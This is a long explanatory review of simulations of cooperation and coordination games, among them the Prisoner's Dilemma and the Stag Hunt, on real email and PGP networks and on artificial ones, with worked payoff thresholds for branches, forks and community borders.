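The sum runs over all communities. For community r, e_r is the share of the network's links that lie inside it, and a_r is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. If links joined their ends at random, a share a_r² would lie inside the community. Suppose the eight-person network divides into two communities, one with Dan, Eva and Gita and one with the other five people. Seven of the nine links then lie inside a community. The two groups have 6 and 12 of the 18 link ends, so random joining would put (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of the links inside, and Q is 7/9 − 5/9 ≈ 0.22.

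Communities in the email network have many links to each other, while those in the PGP network have few. Members of an email community also have fairly similar numbers of links, whereas many PGP communities have a local hub, a member with far more links than the others. The relative gap in links between the best-connected member and the average member is about 5 in the email communities and ranges from 5 to 35 in the PGP communities.

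Lozano and colleagues argue that a local hub stabilises its community in two ways. Most members link directly to the hub and tend to copy it, so the whole community takes on its strategy. If a member at the edge then copies an outsider, the hub's high payoff keeps the other members from following. Such copying is rare anyway because the community has few outside links. In the email network no member has that much influence, so what happens in one community depends much more on neighbouring communities.

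This directly explains why cooperation on the PGP network holds up at high temptation. Lozano and colleagues say less about the shortfall in cooperation at low temptation, but the same inertia would produce it, because a community that settles on defection around a defecting hub is as hard to convert from outside as a cooperating one. A later section gives the numbers for such a standoff.

The follow-up also tracks the share of cooperators over time in four sample communities of each network, at T = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. The share rose and fell largely in sync across communities in the email network, but each community in the PGP network followed its own pattern, as one would expect if communities hardly affect each other.

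The boundaries between communities are less clear than this account suggests. Using a different method, Guimerà and colleagues found nested groups in the email network, with teams inside departments and departments inside larger units. Among groups of up to about 100 people, no size was typical. The highest-modularity division captures only one level of this nesting, and nobody has shown that strategies stop spreading at that level.

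### A test on artificial networks

The email and encryption-key networks differ in many respects, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters. Lozano and colleagues therefore built four artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes in 75 communities. They made homogeneous communities by giving every pair of members the same chance of a link, and communities with local hubs by using the Barabási–Albert method inside each one. Then they added either many or few random links between communities.

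| | Homogeneous communities | Communities with local hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Many links between communities | Email-like: cooperation falls even more than on the real email network | High cooperation |
| Few links between communities | Lower peak and a sharper fall | PGP-like: about half cooperate at every temptation |

The published table of network statistics swaps the labels of two of these networks. It lists one as having homogeneous communities, although its degrees follow a power law, as in a network with hubs. The arrangement given here matches the text, the caption to the results and the follow-up.

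The email-like and PGP-like networks reproduce the contrast between the real networks, despite having little else in common with them. Both have clustering below 0.1, and the PGP-like network has an assortativity of −0.31, compared with 0.238 for the real one. Lozano and colleagues see these differences as the strength of the test, because only the communities can then explain the agreement.

In the PGP-like network, half of the players start as cooperators and about half end as cooperators, whatever the temptation to defect, so the network preserves defection as much as cooperation. When Lozano and colleagues added links between the communities and left the local hubs in place, cooperation rose well above this level. The sparse links between communities, which seem to protect cooperation on the real PGP network at high temptation, were therefore also keeping it from spreading.

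The comparison between communities with and without hubs is weaker, because the two kinds also differ in density. Each community has about 133 members. Judging by the published settings, a member has about 20 links inside a homogeneous community and about six inside a community with hubs. In the earlier work on scale-free networks, cooperation fell as the mean degree rose when players totalled their payoffs, so some of the effect that Lozano and colleagues attribute to hubs may come from having fewer links. The probability of 0.05 for links between communities in the email-like network also looks like a misprint. If it applied to every pair of players, each player would have nearly 500 links outside the community and 20 inside, and the network would have almost no community structure.

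### Planting defectors among cooperators

In the follow-up, Lozano and colleagues examined how many defectors it takes to undo cooperation in a network where everyone already cooperates. They placed the defectors at the nodes with the highest betweenness, which are the nodes on the largest number of shortest paths between other people. In an organisation, this would amount to bribing or blackmailing the people through whom most communication passes.

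On the email network, a single defector in the most central position was enough to bring everyone to defection if the temptation was high enough. Converting about 0.5 per cent of the population, five or six people, led to full defection at any temptation. On the PGP network, full defection required converting at least the top quarter, some 2,670 users. Smaller attacks reduced cooperation only locally, mostly within the communities where they began. Choosing targets by degree instead of betweenness gave very similar results.

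More defectors did not always do more harm on the email network. Lozano and colleagues explain this with a network of 13 players, where a central player has three neighbours, each with three leaves. If only the central player defects, it earns 3T while each neighbour earns 3 from its leaves, so all three neighbours copy the defector. Their leaves then defect too, leaving no cooperators.

If one of the three neighbours also starts as a defector, the central player earns only 2T, because defectors get nothing from each other. When T is below 1.5, that is less than the 3 each of the other two neighbours earns, so they keep cooperating. The second defector turns its own leaves into defectors and then has nobody left to exploit. The central player copies its cooperating neighbours, the second defector copies the central player, and ten of the 13 players end up cooperating. The other three, the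 second defector's leaves, defect permanently, because each earns T from its only neighbour, while that neighbour earns 1 from the central player.

Lozano and colleagues draw lessons from this for the design of organisations. They suggest that the PGP network is robust because it grew spontaneously among people who wanted to help each other, whereas the email network reflects a university's formal structure. They compared only one network of each kind, so this explanation remains a guess.

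### Earlier and parallel work

Five years earlier, Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003), in *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, had run the same game on two online communities of 29,341 and 50,259 members, a different email network with 40,346 nodes, and a karate club with 34 members. Their players also copied the best neighbour, with S = 0, but occasionally one switched strategy at random, in some runs with a probability of one in a thousand per round. The cooperation level jumped between a few values and stayed at each for a long time. Without the random switches, it stayed at one level.

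Holme and colleagues trace the jumps to hubs that have few links to each other. In the first online community, the ten best-connected members had on average 1.6 links within the group of ten, against 6.0 after degree-preserving randomisation. In the karate club, at its intermediate level of cooperation, a cooperator and a defector with no link between them alternate in having the highest payoff, and several members linked to both, including a well-connected one, keep switching between cooperation and defection. The long-lasting intermediate levels disappeared on shuffled networks, but Holme and colleagues could produce them on Barabási–Albert networks by removing links between a few of the largest hubs.

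Like Lozano and colleagues, they found that a real network and a shuffled version with the same degrees can behave very differently, but they attribute this to gaps between hubs rather than to communities. The two accounts are compatible if each community has its own hub, as many do in the PGP network. But the PGP network also has positive assortativity, meaning that its well-connected users tend to know other well-connected users.

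Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007), in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, studied players following the replicator rule on a coauthorship network of 942 genetic programming researchers. Tightly knit communities mostly ended up with one strategy each, and cooperators tended to hold the best-connected positions. A cooperator in a defecting community kept switching strategies, defecting like its neighbours and then cooperating again when it happened to copy a high-payoff cooperator.

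With T = 1.3 and S = 0, cooperation on this network fell from about 73 to 15 per cent when the payoff for mutual defection rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Rescaling the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 doesn't give an equivalent game when players have unequal degrees and earn total payoffs, because a payoff for mutual defection helps defecting hubs. In the rescaled game the change looks modest, with S going from −0.11 to −0.25 and T from 1.33 to 1.38.

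Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2008), in *Cooperation and community structure in social networks*, therefore switched to a payoff scheme under which such shifts don't change the replicator dynamics. Cooperation still survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma on both model and real networks, because cooperators gathered in communities where they had more links to each other.

In the co-author network, cooperation also usually returned to roughly its earlier level after Luthi and colleagues switched a well-connected player and all its like-minded neighbours to the other strategy, even when defectors were in the majority. In the email network, cooperation collapsed after one player switched to defection, but the two tests used different copying rules and starting points. Luthi and colleagues disturbed a mixture of strategies that had already settled, while the email test began with only cooperators.

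Simulations on artificial networks give conflicting results on whether separating communities helps cooperation. *Investigating Cooperativity of Overlapping Community Structures in Social Networks* (2019) reports that Chen and colleagues found fewer links within and between communities can favour cooperation, whereas Lozano and colleagues found more cooperation in their artificial networks when communities had more links between them. All these studies concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, sometimes with Snowdrift alongside. In those games a divided population can be the better outcome, because the alternative is often defection everywhere. Roca and colleagues later also simulated the Stag Hunt, in which everyone would gain if the whole network cooperated, on the email and PGP networks.

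## The same two networks in all four games: where coordination fails

In the Stag Hunt, people in a region that keeps defecting earn nothing from each other, though they could earn 1 per link by cooperating. A population divided between cooperating and defecting regions has therefore failed to coordinate. Roca and colleagues, including all three researchers from the earlier study of the email and PGP networks, ran all four games on both networks to find where this happens.

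They point out that some situations that look like a Prisoner's Dilemma are closer to a Stag Hunt, for instance when people expect to meet again. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 ten times, and a cooperator stops cooperating with any partner who defects. Two cooperators then earn 10 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 0.5 and the defector gains 1.5 in the first meeting, and neither earns anything after that. Dividing these totals by 10 gives S = −0.05 and T = 0.15, which is a Stag Hunt.

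### A sharp border on one network, a gradual slope on the other

For each network and copying rule, Roca and colleagues did 168,100 runs, 100 at each point of the 41 × 41 grid of S and T values. Over much of the grid, both networks behave like the scale-free networks that Santos and colleagues had studied. In particular, cooperation in Snowdrift is much more common than when everyone meets everyone. The simplest bottlenecks form only when T − S is at least 1, so they cannot form in Harmony.

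The two networks differ most in the Stag Hunt. On the email network, as on most model networks, a fairly sharp border on the grid separates payoffs where nearly everyone cooperates from those where nearly everyone defects, with only a small region of divided populations in between. On the PGP network, cooperation gives way to defection gradually, over a wide range of payoffs. This range surrounds where the border would otherwise be, so it covers part of the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as the Stag Hunt.

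As with the averages of Santos and colleagues, a gradual slope alone does not prove that individual runs end with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Roca and colleagues therefore checked individual runs on the PGP network and found that all runs with the same payoffs ended in very similar mixtures, even in longer simulations. The slope appears under both unconditional imitation, which is deterministic, and the replicator rule, which is random, so it does not depend on whether copying involves chance.

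Shuffling the PGP network's links while keeping each node's degree brought back the sharp border. Shuffling the email network in the same way made no significant difference, although Lozano and colleagues had found differences on the line S = 0. The later result probably applies to the overall pattern, since differences along one line are easy to miss on a map of 1,681 games.

### Rewiring the PGP network in stages

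To find the cause, Roca and colleagues focused on the diagonal of the Stag Hunt quadrant where S = −T. There, a defector gains what the exploited cooperator loses, and the formula for the mixed point, S/(S + T − 1), reduces to T. In a fully mixed population, cooperation therefore wins only if the initial share of cooperators exceeds T. If half the population starts as cooperators, cooperation wins only if T is below 0.5.

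Networks with equal degrees do somewhat better than that. Isolated cooperators soon disappear, but dense patches of cooperators absorb the defectors around them and grow until everyone cooperates, even at some values of T between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the network. On the PGP network, something interrupts this growth.

The tests used increasingly strict kinds of rewiring. Under 2K-preserving rewiring, two links may exchange ends only if the number of links between each pair of degrees stays the same. If 300 links join a person with two neighbours to a person with ten, there are still 300 afterwards. 3K-preserving rewiring does the same for triples, each made up of a person and two of their neighbours. Along the diagonal, the results were:

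| Links rewired | What stayed the same | Divided end states |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Every node's degree | Disappear |
| Any | Degrees of linked pairs (2K) | Disappear, except in a narrow range around T = 0.6 |
| Any | Degrees of linked triples (3K) | Remain, as on the original network |
| Links of nodes with degree 7 or less | Degrees of linked pairs | Mostly disappear |
| Links of nodes with a better-connected neighbour | Degrees of linked pairs | Disappear |
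| Links of all other nodes | Degrees of linked pairs | Mostly remain |

The 2K test is the most informative because it preserves the number of each kind of unequal link. Links between poorly and well connected people therefore cannot cause coordination failure by themselves, and how those links are arranged must matter too.

Suppose such rewiring replaces the links Finn–Hugo and Dan–Gita in the eight-person network with Finn–Dan and Gita–Hugo. Everyone keeps their degree, and the network still has five links between degrees 5 and 2, three between degrees 2 and 2, and one between degrees 2 and 1. But the square that gave Dan a second route to Ana is gone. Dan and Finn now form a triangle with Ana, and Hugo is at the end of a longer branch, behind Gita and Eva. A 3K-preserving procedure would forbid this swap, because Finn used to connect a person of degree 5 to a person of degree 1, and now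 nobody does.

The 3K test cannot single out the degrees of triples as the cause. The PGP network has about 24,300 links, and Roca and colleagues report that even after more than 10,000 of the test's exchanges it was almost identical to the original, including its communities, so it should give the same result. The test does show that the effect doesn't depend on exactly who has links to whom. The 2K-preserving exchanges break up communities as well as triples, so both tests are also compatible with the idea that sparse links between communities stop cooperation from spreading.

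To locate the obstacles to coordination, Roca and colleagues rewired the network in stages, exchanging links first only among nodes of degree 2, then among nodes of degree 2 and 3, and so on. The final share of cooperators rose with each step, mostly at values of T below 0.6. Most of the coordination failure had disappeared once they included nodes of degree 7. By then the rewired nodes made up more than 80 per cent of the network but had less than half of all link ends. It therefore seems that the obstacles lie among ordinary users and that the connections between hubs matter less.

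The last two rows of the table are the most direct test of the claim that cooperation stops at links between unequal neighbours. Rewiring everyone who has a better-connected neighbour removed the effect, while rewiring everyone else made only a slight difference. But the first group is probably much larger, because most people in a network with hubs have a neighbour with more links than they have. In the eight-person network, everybody except Ana and Gita does. Large hubs are also hard to rewire, because the method exchanges neighbours between two nodes of the same degree and few nodes share a large hub's degree. The second rewiring may therefore have had little effect partly because it changed less of the network.

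### Counting the people without a second route

If a lack of redundant paths contributes to the failures, the PGP network should have many more people connected by only one path than the email network. Roca and colleagues tested this by counting the nodes outside 2-components. These nodes make up most of the PGP network but a far smaller share of the email network.

A 2-component, where everyone has links to at least two other members, is what network scientists call the 2-core, the part of a network that remains after repeatedly removing leaves until none are left. Being in the 2-core does not guarantee a second route. For example, if two triangles of friends are joined by a single friendship, all six people have at least two neighbours in the set and count as well connected, but cutting that one link separates the triangles. If the PGP network consists of tightly knit communities with few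 links between them, cooperation would be likely to stop spreading at those links, which the count does not identify.

The PGP count also includes many leaves, people with only one connection. Judging by the clustering figures given earlier, between four and five in ten PGP users are probably leaves, so they must make up a large part of the count. In the email network, about one in ten people are leaves if its degrees follow the fitted curve. A leaf can be a small trap of its own, as when Hugo kept defecting next to Finn. But shuffling the PGP network while preserving degrees keeps the same number of leaves, and coordination succeeds in the shuffled network, so the number of leaves alone can't explain why it fails in the original.

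Roca and colleagues did not report the count for the rewired networks, which would have been the natural comparison. Evidence from other networks suggests that it might not have differed much. *Bridges in Complex Networks* (2016) compared many real networks with randomised versions in which each node kept its number of links. Both had about the same share of bridges, which are links whose removal disconnects part of the network. In some of the real networks, however, individual bridges cut off very different amounts of the network than those in the randomised versions did.

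That difference could explain the PGP results. A bridge to a single leaf matters little, while a bridge to a branch of 50 people can leave all 50 defecting. If the real PGP network has more large branches than its shuffled version, the two could behave differently even with the same number of bridges. Serrano and Boguñá also found that the network has a dense interior of nested cores, and in the innermost one every member has at least 31 neighbours within the core. A very dense centre with a sparse outer region would be consistent with both findings, but we cannot tell from the number of nodes outside the 2-core how those nodes are connected.

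So the count supports the claim that the PGP network is more tree-like than the email network, but it does not show that cooperation stops in the extra tree-like regions. The rewiring tests come closer to showing this because they compare the PGP network with altered copies of itself.

### Cooperation lost below T = 0.6, and perhaps saved above it

On the diagonal, the rewired PGP network switches from cooperation to defection at about T = 0.6. Below that value, almost everyone cooperates on the rewired network, so the traps in the real network reduce cooperation. Above it, the rewired network ends in defection, so any cooperators who survive on the real network are a gain. This gain must be smaller than the loss, because partial rewiring mostly changed the results below 0.6. The real network's protection of cooperators is clearer in the earlier simulations on the line S = 0, where the PGP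 network had more cooperation than its shuffled version at high temptation.

The best evidence that separation works in both directions comes from much smaller networks. In *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, Buskens and Snijders (2015) simulated 112,614 connected networks of 2 to 25 players, including every possible network of up to eight. They used 81 versions of the Stag Hunt with different payoffs. Their risk ratio equals the mixed point, so it can be compared with T on the diagonal of Roca and colleagues.

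Buskens and Snijders's players each began with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. After every round, instead of copying anyone, each player worked out which strategy would have earned the highest payoff against the neighbours' choices and moved the probability 0.1 in that direction. The networks varied in segmentation, which Buskens and Snijders define as the share of non-neighbouring pairs of players who are at least three links apart. In the eight-person network, 8 of the 19 non-neighbouring pairs are that far apart, so its segmentation is 0.42.

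The main results for segmentation, estimated by regression with other network features held constant, were:

| Risk | Average share choosing cooperation | Effect of 0.5 more segmentation on cooperation | Effect of 0.5 more segmentation on runs that end divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | From 27 per cent down to 13 | −5 percentage points | +16 percentage points |
| 0.6 to 0.67 | From 8 per cent down to 4 | +5 percentage points | +14 percentage points |
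| Above 0.67 | Below 1 per cent | Close to zero | Close to zero |

At lower risk, segmentation keeps cooperation from spreading to the whole network, but at higher risk, when defection usually wins, it lets cooperation survive in part of the network. Buskens and Snijders also found that the gain at higher risk disappeared once they accounted for how often each network ended divided, as one would expect if segmentation protects cooperators by letting the network end divided.

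The change of sign at 0.6 probably matches the value found on the PGP network only by accident. In the small networks, defection already usually won at any risk above 0.5, and 0.6 is special simply because a player with five neighbours will cooperate if three of them do up to that risk, but needs four above it. The direction of the effects matters more than the exact value at which the sign changes.

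By contrast, in the networks with larger differences in degree, fewer runs ended divided and, at low risk, more players cooperated. Roca and colleagues cite an early version of this study in support of their explanation. It supports the part about missing routes but not the part about unequal degrees, perhaps because of the rule for changing strategy. The number of links a neighbour has affects players who copy rich neighbours, but not players who look only at what their neighbours chose.

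### Coordination on other networks

Two networks are a small sample to generalise from. Buskens and Snijders criticise even much larger comparisons, because whole families of networks can differ in several ways at once. Roca and colleagues treat the email network as evidence that not every real network has traps. They add that a community can contain its own traps, so a divided population may not split neatly along community lines.

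Other real and realistic networks sometimes produce the same failure. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, studied about 1,000 players on random graphs, Barabási–Albert networks, a real network of 1,024 co-authors in genetic programming, and artificial networks grown to resemble social ones. At each step, one randomly chosen player adopted the best reply to its neighbours' current strategies. On the random and Barabási–Albert networks, almost every run of the Stag Hunt ended with everyone using the same strategy. On the artificial social networks, many runs ended with players split between the two strategies, and the border between cooperation and defection was blurred, much as on the PGP network. The co-author network gave very similar results.

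They also tried a simpler game, in which two players got 0.55 each if both chose one strategy, 0.45 each if both chose the other, and nothing if they chose differently. In a typical run on each type of social network, about 17 per cent of the players still used the lower-scoring strategy at the end, concentrated in certain communities. Tomassini and Pestelacci argue that once most members of a community share a strategy, their few links to other communities are not enough to make them switch.

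On other social networks, however, coordination nearly always succeeds. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2012) covers all four games on networks of 4,000 players, with a mean degree of 8, strong clustering, clear communities and well-connected players who tend to be linked to each other. When players updated one at a time by copying their best neighbour, cooperation averaged 0.95 over the whole Stag Hunt quadrant, compared with about 0.5 in a fully mixed population. It was almost as high when all players updated at once. With an average of 0.95, populations can have stayed divided over only a small part of the quadrant, so communities and clustering alone do not produce coordination failure.

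The way these networks are built may explain the contrast with the PGP network. Each newcomer gets one or two random contacts with equal probability, then between zero and five more from among those contacts' neighbours. One newcomer in 12 arrives with a single link. The rest have at least two, and since the existing network is connected, two links always put the newcomer on a loop. At most about 8 per cent of the players can therefore be outside the 2-core, compared with a majority of PGP users. Antonioni and Tomassini did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the view that the lack of alternative paths is what matters.

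Hubs can help or hinder coordination depending on how they connect. In simulations where players copy within their neighbourhood, *Network characteristics enabling efficient coordination* (2016) found that scale-free networks reach the better outcome more often than small-world networks, which are mostly regular with a few long-distance links. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022), which reviews such results, notes that Buskens and Snijders used very small networks and that other work did not confirm the benefit of unequal degrees. Tomassini and Pestelacci, for instance, found hardly any difference between random and scale-free networks.

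In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) count the states in which no player wants to change. Their players also choose best replies, and in networks of 30 players the number of these states falls as degrees become more unequal and as clustering rises. But one artificial network they describe, a chain of hubs that each have their own leaves, has an enormous number of them.

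Suppose each hub in the chain has three leaves, the two end hubs have a fourth, and the mixed point is between 0.4 and 0.6. A hub inside the chain then has five neighbours, and its three leaves always follow it. Even if both neighbouring hubs use the other strategy, three of its five neighbours agree with it, so it keeps its strategy. Each hub and its leaves can therefore settle on either strategy whatever the others do. With ten hubs, and 42 players in all, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resting states, and 1,022 of them contain both strategies. The existence of these divided states does not make them likely. In simulations by Xia and colleagues on networks without this special structure, the most frequent outcome was that everyone chose the same strategy.

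More sophisticated players do not necessarily do better. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026), players reason about what others know, and each observes only what lies within a certain distance. On a network with bottlenecks at every scale, such as a long line, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose the safe action, however far the players can see. Bottlenecks in this theory therefore prevent the risky but better choice altogether, rather than leaving the population divided.

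In simulations, how long the divisions last depends heavily on whether players make mistakes. Tomassini and Pestelacci repeated their Stag Hunt with a 2 per cent chance of error each time a player updated. On the social networks, the border between cooperation and defection became sharp again, and runs usually ended with a single strategy. An error can introduce the other strategy into a community, and from there it may take over. In their simpler game, errors made the social networks better than the random and scale-free ones at reaching the better strategy when the two payoffs were close.

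Occasional switches to a strategy that no neighbour used reunited the smaller social networks. Roca and colleagues did not test this kind of error, which neither of their two copying rules allows. They did find similar results with the Moran rule, under which players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, so the divisions on the PGP network withstand some errors in copying.

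## How a bottleneck forms, with worked numbers

On the PGP network, cooperation tends to stop at links between people with few neighbours and people with more. The reason lies in what the two people at the ends of such a link earn. In their study of grids, Roca and colleagues write each payoff as a count of neighbours. A cooperator with c cooperating and d defecting neighbours earns c + dS. A defector with q cooperating neighbours earns qT, because other defectors add nothing. The defector can copy the cooperator only if

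c + dS > qT.

Every threshold in this section comes from this comparison and the two copying rules.

### One link between two regions

Suppose a single link joins a region where everyone cooperates to a region where everyone defects. The cooperator at the link has k neighbours, of whom k − 1 cooperate, and earns k − 1 + S. The defector at the other end earns T. Roca and colleagues conclude that cooperation can cross only if

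k > T − S + 1.

The defector's own number of neighbours doesn't matter, since all the others defect and pay nothing.

In the Stag Hunt with T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, k must exceed 2.2. A cooperator with five links, one of them to a defector, earns 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and can convert that defector, who has two links and earns 0.6. If the two swap strategies, the cooperator with two links earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and can't convert the defector with five links, who still earns 0.6. Cooperation can therefore spread across this link only from the node with five links to the node with two.

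A bottleneck can form without a hub. In the games Roca and colleagues study, T − S is never above 3, so five links are always enough to convert the defector, and in much of the Stag Hunt three are. Having three links instead of two can therefore decide whether cooperation crosses. This fits the rewiring results, in which changing the links of people with seven neighbours or fewer removed most of the coordination failure.

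If the defecting region has another entrance, a one-way link need not matter. Where it has no other, the region keeps defecting.

### Branches and forks

The simplest region with a single entrance is a branch: a well-connected cooperator, then a person with two links, then a defector who has no other cooperating neighbour. The middle person copies the well-paid cooperator but then earns only 1 + S, while the defector earns T. Cooperation therefore moves down the branch only if

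T < 1 + S.

This is the earlier condition with k = 2. Ana, Finn and Hugo form such a branch in the eight-person network. Hugo compares payoffs only with Finn, so Ana's high payoff makes no difference to Hugo.

*Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* also uses the line T = 1 + S to mark where the safer choice changes. Above it, defecting earns more on average than cooperating against a partner who is equally likely to do either. The same line applies to a long branch because both people at the border have one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so they face the same even mixture. A fully mixed population that starts half cooperating also tips towards defection above this line, so a plain branch does harm only on networks that would otherwise do better than such a population.

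Forks are worse. If the person in the middle leads on to n defectors instead of one, each of them costs that person S, and the condition becomes

T < 1 + nS.

Along the line S = −T, this condition becomes T < 1/(n + 1). Cooperation passes a plain branch if T is below 1/2, a two-way fork below 1/3 and a three-way fork below 1/4. Roca and colleagues attribute the gradual slope on the PGP network to its mixture of many such structures. At T = 0.55, cooperation passes none of them. At 0.45 it passes the branches, and at 0.3 it also passes the two-way forks. As T falls further, it passes larger forks too, so the share of cooperators rises in many small steps.

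The thresholds also imply that most of the lost cooperation must come from forks and other harder cases. Plain branches can account for losses only between T = 0.5 and about 0.6, where the rewired PGP network switches to defection, so the harder cases must cause the loss below 0.5. Roca and colleagues did not count the forks of each size in the network, so their argument explains why the slope is gradual but doesn't predict its shape. Forks must still be common, because anyone connected to several leaves and one contact with a high payoff is a fork, and many PGP users are leaves.

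Forks are harder for cooperation to pass than branches only when S is negative. In Snowdrift, S is positive, so each defecting neighbour adds to the middle person's payoff. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.3, the middle person earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 at a branch, which is less than 1.5, so cooperation is blocked. At a two-way fork they earn 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, which is more than 1.5, so cooperation gets through.

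A community around a defecting hub is a very large fork. For example, two communities, one cooperating and one defecting, might each have a hub and ten members. Members are linked only to their own hub, except for one link between a member of each community. At T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, the cooperator on that link earns 0.4 and the defector earns 0.6. Under unconditional imitation, neither strategy spreads, because the defector earns more than the cooperator and the cooperator's own hub earns 10.

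Lowering the stakes to T = 0.4 and S = −0.4 opens the border but not the community:

1. The cooperator at the border now earns 0.6 and the defector 0.4, so the defector switches.
2. The new cooperator also earns 0.6, against 0.4 for the defecting hub, and the hub switches as well.
3. The hub now has one cooperating and nine defecting neighbours and earns 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. Each of the nine earns 0.4 and keeps defecting.

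The hub keeps cooperating because its one cooperating neighbour earns 2, the highest payoff it can see. Converting the other nine neighbours to cooperation from outside would require T below 1/10.

A head start changes this. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, work out how many leaves of a star must already cooperate, along with the hub, for the rest to follow. With N players in the star, the number must exceed

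(T − S(N − 1))/(1 − S).

For a hub with ten leaves at T = 0.4 and S = −0.4, this is 3.1, so four cooperating leaves are enough. Half the players cooperate at the start of a simulation, so a cooperating hub usually has at least four cooperating leaves from the first round. The fork thresholds therefore apply to regions that have already settled on defection.

### Which extra links open a trap

Under the copying rule, many second paths do not open a trap, even though Roca and colleagues' claim that traps need a lack of redundant paths suggests that they would.

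In the eight-person network, Gita has two routes to Ana, one through Dan and one through Eva, while Hugo has only one, through Finn. After the first round at T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, Dan and Eva cooperate. Each earns 1 from Ana and loses 0.6 to Gita, for a total of 0.4. Gita exploits both of them and earns 1.2, so she is further from switching to cooperation than Hugo, who earns 0.6. Nothing changes after this under unconditional imitation, and six of the eight cooperate permanently.

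Gita converts when 1 + S > 2T. Along S = −T, this means T < 1/3, compared with T < 1/2 for Hugo. The threshold falls with each further route through someone with only two links, to 1/4 for three routes and 1/5 for four. The effect also occurs in Harmony, which is not a dilemma. With T = 0.9 and S = 0.1, Dan and Eva earn 1.1 each and Gita earns 1.8. She would earn 2 by cooperating, but she keeps defecting because she copies only neighbours who earn more than she does.

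Adding one link at a time to the network, once these six people cooperate, gives the following:

| Defector and links | Condition for switching | Threshold on S = −T | At T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo, behind Finn | 1 + S > T | 1/2 | Defects |
| Gita, behind Dan and Eva | 1 + S > 2T | 1/3 | Defects |
| Gita, after adding Dan–Eva | 2 + S > 2T | 2/3 | Cooperates |
| Gita, after adding Dan–Ben | 2 + S > 2T | 2/3 | Cooperates |
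| Gita, after adding Ana–Gita | 5 + S > 3T | Always met in the Stag Hunt | Cooperates |
| Gita and Hugo, after adding Gita–Hugo | Neither condition improves | 1/3 and 1/2 | Both defect |

The last row matters for how Roca and colleagues measured redundancy, by counting the people outside 2-components. Once Gita and Hugo are linked, everybody has at least two neighbours and lies on a loop, and cutting any one link separates nobody. The count falls from two to zero, yet Gita and Hugo still defect.

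To switch to cooperation, Gita needs only one cooperating neighbour who earns more than she does. A link to Ana gives her one directly. A link between Dan and Eva also works, because it gives each of them a second cooperating neighbour and raises each of their payoffs to 1.4, above Gita's 1.2. The triangles this link creates are not essential, because a link between Dan and Ben raises Dan's payoff just as much.

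Still, triangles make such support likely. In their study of grids, Roca and colleagues describe how someone who has just copied a cooperator is often also linked to that cooperator's other neighbours, most of whom cooperate. The new cooperator therefore starts with several cooperating neighbours and can pass the strategy on.

How well this works depends on the number of people with support from outside. Consider a clique, a group of n people who all have links to each other, in which g members each have one link to a well-paid cooperator outside. These g members switch and then earn g + (n − g)S each. The others earn gT. The rest of the clique follows if

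g(1 − T) + (n − g)S > 0,

which is the condition for cooperation to win when everyone meets everyone and a share g/n cooperates. Along S = −T, the share must exceed T. A clique of five with one outside link needs T below 1/5, no better than a four-way fork, while three members with outside links raise the threshold to 3/5. Roca and colleagues also list a clique among their examples, but the first condition they print for it seems to contain a misprint, since any group would meet it when S is negative.

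A second cooperating neighbour can keep a defector from switching. Segovia-Martin studies the case S = 0, in which a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours converts a defector with q of them only if m > qT. At T = 1.6, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, which is enough to convert a defector who earns 1.6 from one cooperating neighbour, but not one who earns 3.2 from two. Cooperators left over from the random start can therefore block a growing group, even if they disappear soon afterwards.

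### The same obstacle against defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 + S is always less than T, so cooperation can never spread down a branch into a region of defectors. But the condition k > T − S + 1 also determines whether a cooperator can withstand a defecting neighbour.

With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the condition is k > 3. A cooperating hub with four links, one of them to a defector, earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The defector earns 1.5, so the hub never copies it. With three links, the cooperator also earns 1.5. With two, it earns 0.5 and may copy the defector.

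The protection weakens quickly as the hub gains more contact with the outside. If d of its k neighbours defect, and none of them has another cooperating neighbour, the hub earns more than each of them only if

k > T + d(1 − S).

In this example, a hub with d defecting neighbours needs more than 1.5 + 1.5d links to earn more than each of them, provided they exploit no one else. That means more than 3 links for one defector, 4.5 for two and 6 for three. A hub with four links earns more than a single defecting neighbour, but next to two defectors it earns only 2 − 1 = 1, while each of them earns 1.5. The hub needs even more links when a defector can exploit other cooperators too. If its one defecting neighbour is also linked to another cooperator, that neighbour earns 3, and the hub needs five links instead of four.

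Extra links between a cooperating community and its surroundings therefore spread cooperation outwards when the cooperators at the border earn more than their neighbours, but expose more of the group to exploitation when they earn less. This is why the PGP network's sparse links between communities could protect cooperation at high temptation and hold it back at low temptation.

Under unconditional imitation, a branch stops defection too. Suppose a hub is followed by a line of two cooperators and then a defector, again with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The cooperator next to the defector earns 0.5, and the defector earns 1.5. But the other cooperator in the line earns 2, the highest payoff among the border cooperator's neighbours, so the border cooperator keeps cooperating. This holds for any T below 2, which is almost the whole range that the simulations cover.

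### Frozen and flickering borders

The replicator rule leads to a different kind of border, because a player may not pick the richest neighbour. In the line of cooperators just described, the player at the border will eventually pick the defector and switch. The next cooperator in the line then earns 0.5 and will eventually switch too. The defectors further out cannot return to cooperation, because the only cooperating neighbour they could copy earns less than they do. Defection moves up the line until it reaches the last player before the hub.

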